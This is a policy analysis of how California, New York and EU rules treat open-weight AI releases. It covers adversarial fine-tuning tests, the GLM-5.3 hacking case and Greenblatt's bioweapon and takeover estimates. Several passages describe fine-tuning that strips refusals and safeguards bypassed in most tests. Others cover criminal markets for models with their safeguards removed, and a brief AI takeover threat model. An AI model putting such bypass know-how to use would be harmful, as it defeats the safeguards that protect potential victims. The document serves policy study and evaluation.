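California and New York require a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. In California, the framework must describe how the developer approaches defining and assessing its capability thresholds, applying safeguards, and reviewing both before deciding to deploy. New York requires the framework to cover the same topics "in detail". The developer chooses its own thresholds, and neither law prohibits releasing a model that exceeds them.

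By the time it deploys a model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outsiders took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a model card. The developer can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety if published, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. A company could probably comply without publishing the passing scores that METR wanted from OpenAI.

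Neither California's law nor New York's mentions testing after adversarial fine-tuning. Both define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that the developer's deployment will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Since researchers have shown for years that fine-tuning removes refusals, a regulator could argue that a downloaded model's misuse is foreseeable. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a general definition and doesn't specify which tests a developer should run.

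The same definition weakens one argument from marginal risk. A developer can disregard information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, but only if that source isn't another general-purpose AI model. It can't disregard what its model provides just because a rival's open-weight model provides it too, though it could still argue that its own release wouldn't "materially contribute" to the harm. The definition is narrower for hacking, where it covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a criminal closely directs may fall outside it.

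A company's promises can fill part of the gap, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its framework. In its April 2026 framework, Meta promises capability training before an open-weight release. If that document counts as Meta's framework under the law, Meta could be fined up to $1 million for skipping the training on a covered model. OpenAI's instruction to fine-tune open-weight models is in its Preparedness Framework, but the document it wrote to comply with California's law doesn't mention open weights. That omission makes OpenAI's promise harder to enforce. The risk of fines also gives any developer a reason to keep its legally binding promises vague.

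New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but doesn't cover thresholds or test results. The office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so it could require fine-tuning results without a new law.

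Neither California nor New York requires an outsider to check the developer's account. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's July briefing.

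### How close the EU comes to requiring adversarial fine-tuning

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Companies can sign the Code or show that they comply with the Act in some other adequate way.

Signatories to the Code must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to each risk scenario. The Code lists fine-tuning as one way to do this. It defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, so that testers can measure the full range of capabilities that people are likely to attain. This definition fits capability training better than merely removing refusals.

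The developer of an open-weight model has to write scenarios for several kinds of risk, including biological weapons. One scenario might involve a group with machine-learning skills and a million dollars. This group could download the weights and train them on specialist data, so the developer would have to do roughly the same before judging the risk.

However, the developer writes the scenarios. If they include only individuals with ordinary computers, a much weaker test would match them. Because the Code mentions fine-tuning only as an example, a developer could also claim that another method was just as good. The Code is best read as requiring adversarial fine-tuning for any highly capable open-weight model that a skilled attacker might want, but the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, does not appear to have confirmed this publicly.

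A second provision requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. The more the developer's risk finding depends on these safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. A company that relies on refusals to make an open-weight model safe would have to show that they survive fine-tuning, which they generally don't. If it instead argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability, it has less need to test the refusals, but its case depends on how well it tried to elicit that ability.

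OpenAI's gpt-oss study comes closest to what these rules describe. Thinking Machines reported testing only helpful-only variants, which would not match what a well-funded attacker could produce. DeepSeek's test without server filters, as the press described it, is further from what the rules describe.

### Safety margins and "similarly safe" models

The European Commission's Code also requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do, and people disabling the safeguards, all of which are more likely once the weights are public.

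The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, but unlike DeepSeek's policy, it explicitly requires one for every identified risk.

A developer can skip some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It then needn't hire outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report on the model, for example. The conditions are much stricter than in the comparisons that Thinking Machines and DeepSeek make with existing models:

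- The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk process, with a report to the AI Office.
- The developer must know enough about it, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models. For a rival's model, the developer needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights.
- The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, within a negligible margin of error, although the developer may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
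- No known difference between the two models, including in their safeguards and what users can do with them, may make the new one materially riskier.

The last condition prevents a developer from treating a hosted model and an open-weight model as equally safe just because they have the same scores. The Code lists the release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards as sources of risk. The first condition rules out a rival's recent model that never went through the process. Models from before July 2025 qualify more easily, but today's leading open-weight models would score higher than they did.

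Small increases in capability could still add up, because a model slightly more capable than its reference can go through the process and become the reference for the next model. Each model would also have to pass the developer's acceptance criteria, so the increases should stop at the fixed tier if the tests are accurate.

### Duties that lose force after release, and those that remain

Under the Code, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards, restrict access, or withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. After publishing weights, it can still release a safer version, change the licence or delete its download page, but none of these affects copies already downloaded. The Code explicitly ends the duty to protect weights from theft once they are published, and the state laws' requirements on securing weights cover only unreleased ones.

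Asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said on September 11, 2026, that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a recall order couldn't reach existing copies of an open-weight model either, so the Commission's power to examine a model and demand changes is most useful before publication.

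Incident reporting survives release, with different deadlines:

| | Deadline | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery | Harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of lost control, deception or tampering with weights |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe it happened | The same |
| EU Code | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cyber breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

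In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But a company that can't see how people use its model may learn of an incident only from the news, or not at all. The European Commission's Code partly addresses this by requiring monitoring after release. Its examples include searching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of the model's use, which a developer can do without seeing anyone's requests.

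One of the states' categories covers unauthorised modification of weights that leads to death or injury. It may also be of little use for open weights, because their licences generally authorise modification.

The EU Code goes furthest in requiring developers to correct their assessments. They must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds, for instance because of a serious incident or better test methods. If the model is among their most capable, they must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The state laws let developers amend incident reports but do not explicitly require them to revise a risk summary when outsiders have made the model more dangerous. A developer that kept repeating the old finding could still violate the ban on materially misleading statements.

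### One release under all three regimes

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has signed the EU Code and plans to publish the weights on March 1, 2027. Its danger threshold is a score of 60 on a 100-question biology test. The version it plans to release scores 5 because it refuses most questions. The helpful-only variant scores 50, and capability training raises that to 58.

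| When | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| During training | The framework is already online. In New York, the company has filed its disclosure statement. | The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 operations. |
| By February 15 | Nothing new | The company approves its framework, including measurable tiers, and gives it to the AI Office within five business days. |
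| By March 1 | The company publishes summaries of its risk assessment, the results and outsiders' involvement. | The company sends the AI Office its full report on the model, or an interim one. |
| By March 22 | Nothing new | The full report is due if the company sent an interim one. |

To comply with the state laws, the company might write that it tested the model for biological risks, including after fine-tuning, and found it below the threshold. This arguably summarises the assessment and its result, but readers would not learn that the model was only two points below the threshold. If the company published only the score of 5 while knowing about the 58, it would risk making a misleading statement.

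A company that had never tried capability training could honestly report that its model was ten points below the threshold even without refusals. The state laws therefore require developers to be honest about the tests they have run, but give them little reason to run the tests most likely to produce worrying results.

The EU report has to include the score of 58 out of 100, an explanation of how the testers obtained it, at least five random samples of the model's answers, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company must also justify its safety margin and describe foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would fail. A two-point margin would be hard to defend because, if the questions are treated as a random sample, the score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, before allowing for better training data or tools. The Code sets no minimum, so the company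 could still decide that two points were enough, but it would have to give the AI Office its reasons.

However, the AI Office might see the evidence too late. If it believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report that contains the justification but not the full test results. Those results could arrive 15 business days after the weights have been released and can no longer be recalled.

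If an outside team fine-tuned the published model to a score of 66 in June, the company would have to update its EU report within a reasonable time and send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. It would also have to reconsider whether the risk was acceptable, with few ways left to reduce it. Neither California nor New York would require a new summary unless the company released a new or substantially modified model.

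If someone then used a retrained copy in an attack that seriously injured 20 people, the company would have 15 days to report it under EU rules after learning of its model's involvement. The incident would probably not count as a catastrophe in California or New York, where the threshold is more than 50 people. If the attack seriously injured 60 people, the company would have 72 hours to report to New York and 15 days to report to California.

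### Which developers fall under the rules?

OpenAI easily meets the revenue test, but gpt-oss-120b probably falls below every computing threshold. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours, which at a typical speed of about 4 × 10^14 operations a second comes to roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and 3% of the American one. These rules therefore probably would not have required OpenAI's fine-tuning study of the model, the most detailed yet published. OpenAI has signed the EU Code, according to the Commission's list as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, so the Code would apply to a larger open-weight model from the company.

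Developers haven't published enough about the newer models to show whether they cross the compute thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Inkling, which uses 41 billion parameters at a time, would reach the EU's threshold after about 41 trillion tokens and the one in California and New York after about 400 trillion. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would need almost the same amounts. Reinforcement learning also counts toward the total and could add a lot, but models like these could plausibly exceed the EU's threshold while staying below the two states'.

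Meta clearly has enough revenue to owe the full state disclosures if Muse Spark Open passed 10^26 operations. A summary in the model card on release day could then satisfy California's law, even though the full evaluation report was still to come. Meta refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*. It must still comply with the AI Act for any systemic-risk model it offers in Europe, but has to demonstrate compliance in another way.

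Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 and almost certainly earned less than $500 million the year before. Even if training Inkling took more than 10^26 operations, California would require only the basic report from the company, without a risk assessment. In the EU, the company could simplify some of its reporting because of its size, but it would not be exempt.

The American laws would apply to Moonshot and DeepSeek only if the companies met both tests, and no public figures appear to establish that either does. Collecting a penalty from a company based in China could also be difficult. The EU's rules expressly cover foreign companies that offer models in Europe, so both would have duties there for any model trained with over 10^25 operations. Neither appears to have signed the Code, but the four risk areas in DeepSeek's policy match the Code's list almost exactly,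 which suggests DeepSeek had the EU's rules in mind.

The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No regulator in the three jurisdictions appears to have publicly penalised a developer over an open-weight release.

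## Why a release that cannot be undone raises the cost of a wrong finding

Developers cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded, even if disclosure laws make them correct what they published about the model. A wrong finding about an open-weight model is therefore more harmful than the same mistake about a hosted one, so a smaller potential harm is enough to justify more testing before release. The case for more testing is strongest when it is likely to uncover a danger, and weakest when rivals are about to publish an equally dangerous model. By autumn 2026 attackers were using open-weight models, but nobody has shown how many of their attacks depended on those models.

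### Later training can overtake a finding

A developer tests a model with the training methods and tools that exist at the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss researchers, for instance, gave the model a simple browser or terminal and acknowledged that better software for organising its work might have raised its scores. Anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can later add such software or retrain the model with a better method.

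The Chinese developer Z.AI has shown how much a model can gain within two months. It published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February, and UK AISI found the same on its narrower hacking tasks. In August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, writing on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Its score on ExploitBench more than doubled to 54.4%, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute later found in its own tests that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

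Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to trusted defenders in April because it could build complete exploits by itself. A finding based on GLM-5.2's hacking scores in June would have underestimated the hacking ability Z.AI achieved with the same base model by August.

An outsider might not have managed this, because Z.AI has its own training software and an outsider might have had to start from the finished GLM-5.2 instead of its base. Z.AI also deliberately pursued part of the gain. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Yet Z.AI calls the ability "emergent" and writes that it developed "faster than we expected", so even the developer underestimated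 what more training would do.

Extra training does not always produce gains this large. OpenAI trained gpt-oss further, but the model was already heavily trained and barely improved at hacking. CAISI, however, considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, so a strong model can still have a lot of room to improve. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also improved greatly with more post-training. These measurements all concern hacking, and no comparable one for biology appears to be public.

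### Two weeks of testing before release

Z.AI initially held back the weights of GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason to delay an open release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, after which Z.AI published the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

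Much of the independent testing came later. On September 17, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than any other open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. In late October, the security firm Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the firm's strongest result from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

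Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it has an interest in finding open ones unsafe. But CAISI and Irregular also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable, and weak safeguards matter less in a model whose refusals anyone can remove. If Z.AI had kept the model hosted, it could have responded to each of these reports by tightening its filters or restricting access. Z.AI can still improve its next model, but it can't change the existing copies of GLM-5.3.

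### An illustrative model of waiting

A simple calculation shows how much irreversibility matters. Suppose a developer believes its model is below the danger threshold but thinks there is a probability *p* that it is wrong. Releasing the model now brings a benefit *B* and, if the model is dangerous, a harm *H*, so the expected value of release is *B* − *pH*.

The developer could instead wait and keep testing. If the model is dangerous, the extra tests reveal this with chance *s*, and the developer never releases it. Otherwise it releases the model late and loses a share *d* of the benefit. The expected value of waiting is:

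(1 − *ps*)(1 − *d*)*B* − *p*(1 − *s*)*H*

Waiting is better when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the benefit it is expected to lose:

*psH* > *B*[1 − (1 − *ps*)(1 − *d*)]

With *p* = 0.05, *s* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, the left side is 0.025*H* and the right side is 0.1225*B*. The developer should therefore wait if the harm would be more than 4.9 times the benefit.

Now suppose the developer could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble and so cut the harm to a tenth. Waiting would then prevent only a tenth as much harm, so the harm would have to be more than 49 times the benefit to justify it. If the harm were 20 times the benefit, the best choice would depend on whether the developer could withdraw the model:

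| | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot withdraw the model | 0 | 0.38*B* |
| Can withdraw it and cut the harm to a tenth | 0.90*B* | 0.83*B* |

The same 5% chance of error is tolerable for the hosted model but not for the open-weight one.

The result depends on how likely the extra tests are to find the danger and how much of the benefit the developer loses by waiting. If the tests had only a 10% chance of finding the danger, waiting would be better only if the harm exceeded about 21 times the benefit, because the delay would usually reveal nothing. If the developer offered the model online in the meantime, as in a staged release, it might lose only 2% of the benefit, and waiting would be better once the harm exceeded 1.8 times the benefit.

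The calculation also ignores that benefit and harm fall on different people. A developer gains customers and reputation from a release, while the victims of an attack are mostly other people. A company that counts only its own losses will release too early even if it estimates every probability correctly.

### What a published finding adds

Disclosing a finding puts a dated claim on record, though it doesn't make the release easier to reverse. Suppose a developer reports in March that its model is below the threshold even after fine-tuning, and a university team fine-tunes the model past the threshold in June. Anyone can then see that the finding was wrong and, if both sides describe their methods, why.

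The developer can then correct the record, warn the people most likely to face attacks, and test its next model with the method that succeeded. Other developers can learn from the error too. All of this helps with future releases, but people who already have the weights can ignore it.

A finding has to be fairly precise to be proved wrong. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen. Developers could state their threshold determinations similarly. For example, a developer might predict that nobody with $1 million of computing and public data will raise its model's score above 60 on a named test within two years. A finding of no "material incremental risk," a standard Thinking Machines uses but doesn't define, is much harder to refute.

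### Incentives to test more, or less

A developer that expects outsiders to check its finding has a reason to try their methods first. Some of those outsiders will be competitors, as Anthropic was when it assessed GLM-5.3, and competitors have a strong reason to look for mistakes. A developer that publishes a misleading finding may also face a penalty under the disclosure laws. Careful testing is a smaller burden than having a rival show, a month after release, that the company missed something obvious.

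But a developer can also protect itself from blame by not testing how dangerous fine-tuning could make its model. If the test produces a score near the danger threshold, the developer can withhold the model, delay it, or release it with the score on record. If it releases the model and an attack follows, regulators and victims' lawyers would ask why it went ahead despite the score. A developer that had never run the test would have no such score to explain. A worrying score would be especially unwelcome just before an open-weight release, because the developer could not fix the released model afterwards.

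The developers that publish most are also the easiest to criticise. Readers can look for weak points in OpenAI's detailed gpt-oss scores, but Thinking Machines gave them no figures to dispute. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to publish less if the law requires only a summary. Requiring every developer to state whether it had tried capability training, and with what budget, would reduce the advantage of publishing less, because readers could see when a company had not run the test.

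A company can also weaken its commitment by promising to avoid "significant" uplift without defining it, or by raising its threshold when a model approaches it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts that a company may have good reasons to weaken a commitment. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025), he asks that it make a clear public case that discusses the real downsides, though he doubts companies will. If the company published a specific enough threshold, outsiders can at least notice the change.

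### The case for publishing anyway

The usual defence of open weights in cybersecurity is that defenders can use them too. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. He adds that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation. On this view, how quickly each side adopts the technology matters most, and restrictions could slow defenders more than attackers.

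GLM-5.3 gives the argument some support. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.AI used it to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old. But Z.AI worked with universities and security companies and announced these results before it published the weights. Anthropic's trusted partners also found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview, a closed model. Controlled access can therefore provide a large part of the defensive benefit. Open weights add the most benefit for people who would never be given such access.

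Saxe may also be too optimistic about timing. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The defensive argument is weaker still for biology. A software maker can distribute a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop and deliver.

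Releasing a model's weights also helps safety research. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose weights let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. A developer could give selected researchers similar access to a closed model, but it would then choose who could investigate its product.

Weights that a developer keeps private can also be stolen. A thief who copies them gets everything a downloader would, and the developer may not know. However, theft from a well-protected company is difficult, and a thief who wants an advantage has reason not to share the model, whereas publishing the weights makes them available to everyone immediately. The risk of theft is a good reason to improve security and makes withholding the weights somewhat less valuable, but withholding them still helps.

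The hardest objection to answer is that rivals will publish an equivalent model. UK AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 comparable to a closed model only four months older, at least on some hacking tests. If this pattern holds, withholding weights would delay attackers by months. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that company guardrails will eventually fail as smaller, cheaper open models spread.

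In the illustrative model, suppose 80% of the harm would happen anyway because of a rival's release. Waiting then prevents only a fifth as much harm, so the harm has to exceed 24.5 times the benefit to justify waiting, instead of 4.9 times. But a rival's equivalent model would also provide much of the same benefit, and if that share is also 80%, the required ratio returns to 4.9. A developer therefore can't consistently argue that its model adds no danger because others are just as capable while still counting the model's full benefits.

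A few months can also be valuable if defenders use them. One company's caution may also influence its rivals. Baptista and Chen note that Z.AI described its limited release in language that echoed Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, although in this case the caution gained only two weeks.

### Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons

In June 2025, Greenblatt considered what would happen if models at the level of Anthropic's Opus 4 became available as open weights. Anthropic had announced that it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons. Greenblatt expects open release at that level to kill many people, but still thinks it may be worthwhile.

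Greenblatt estimates that releasing such models openly would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping them closed with good safeguards. This is an average over possible futures, most of which contain no disaster. Nearly all of the deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. He puts the death toll of COVID at about 30 million and expects open models at this level to raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about three times as large, or some of the pandemics would have to be deadlier than COVID. He does expect a few extreme events to account for much of the harm, and he calls the estimate very uncertain.

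If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year amount to an annual loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights are that large, and he would consider release harmful on balance if those were the only benefits.

The risk of an AI takeover, in which people permanently lose control to AI systems, changes his conclusion. He puts the chance at roughly 30%. Open weights might reduce it by helping researchers outside the big companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He expects takeover and other AI risks to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people, so cutting that total by one part in 16,000 would offset a year's 100,000 deaths from bioterrorism.

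The conclusion therefore depends mainly on whether open weights reduce the risk of takeover at all. Greenblatt acknowledges that they also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he considers probably bad. If that effect were even slightly larger than the benefit to safety research, open release would increase the risk of takeover as well as causing deaths. He doesn't try to work out in detail which effect is larger. Someone who considers takeover unlikely, or thinks companies could give safety researchers enough access to closed models, would also have much less reason to accept the deaths.

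Greenblatt doesn't recommend releasing such models. He describes release as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thinks a company that did so without a decision by an impartial third party would be acting aggressively. But he advises people whose main concern is takeover not to campaign against these releases. He expects open release of more capable models to be harmful once they can greatly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help.

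Greenblatt's estimate is harder to act on because a release cannot be undone. The expected deaths recur every year, and he thinks the danger would grow as scientists publish more about dangerous viruses. If a release seemed reasonable at a lower threshold and the model later turned out to be over a higher one, nobody could reverse the decision. But he thinks stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk at the first level, and that filtering virology out of the training data might cut it to a half or a third.

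### Attacks using open models in autumn 2026

By the summer, criminals could get unrestricted AI from underground marketplaces that sold custom models, AI hacking services, and models with their safeguards bypassed, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). The article also notes that attackers gained more options outside monitored services as open-weight models improved.

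The NCSC then reported on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed their greater speed and lower cost largely to "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Security professionals had developed these frameworks to test their own defences, but attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", the latter being people who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

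Tools like these frameworks can make a model more dangerous after its release. But the NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models rather than resold access to closed ones, so we can't tell from its statement how much of the rise depended on open weights. It also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were fairly easy to detect, although the agency warned that later frameworks might be stealthier.

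The evidence had looked different earlier that month. On November 3, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the surge in newly discovered flaws. A flaw that somebody reports and fixes may never lead to an attack. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says AI's cyber risks began to materialise with October's wave of critical flaws, but he sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working.

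Fasano and colleagues concluded from tests, not observed crimes, that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged that defenders would benefit too. Blanco reports that as of October 6, more than a month after Z.AI published the weights, Lambert had found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert considered this a point against banning open models. It is weak evidence, because a month is short and an attacker who runs the model privately leaves the developer no record. Investigators may notice that an attack was unusually fast without ever learning which weights were used.

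The clearest established misuse of open-weight models involves image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. There appears to be no public record of a major biological attack using an AI model, so developers still have to judge that danger from tests and estimates like Greenblatt's.
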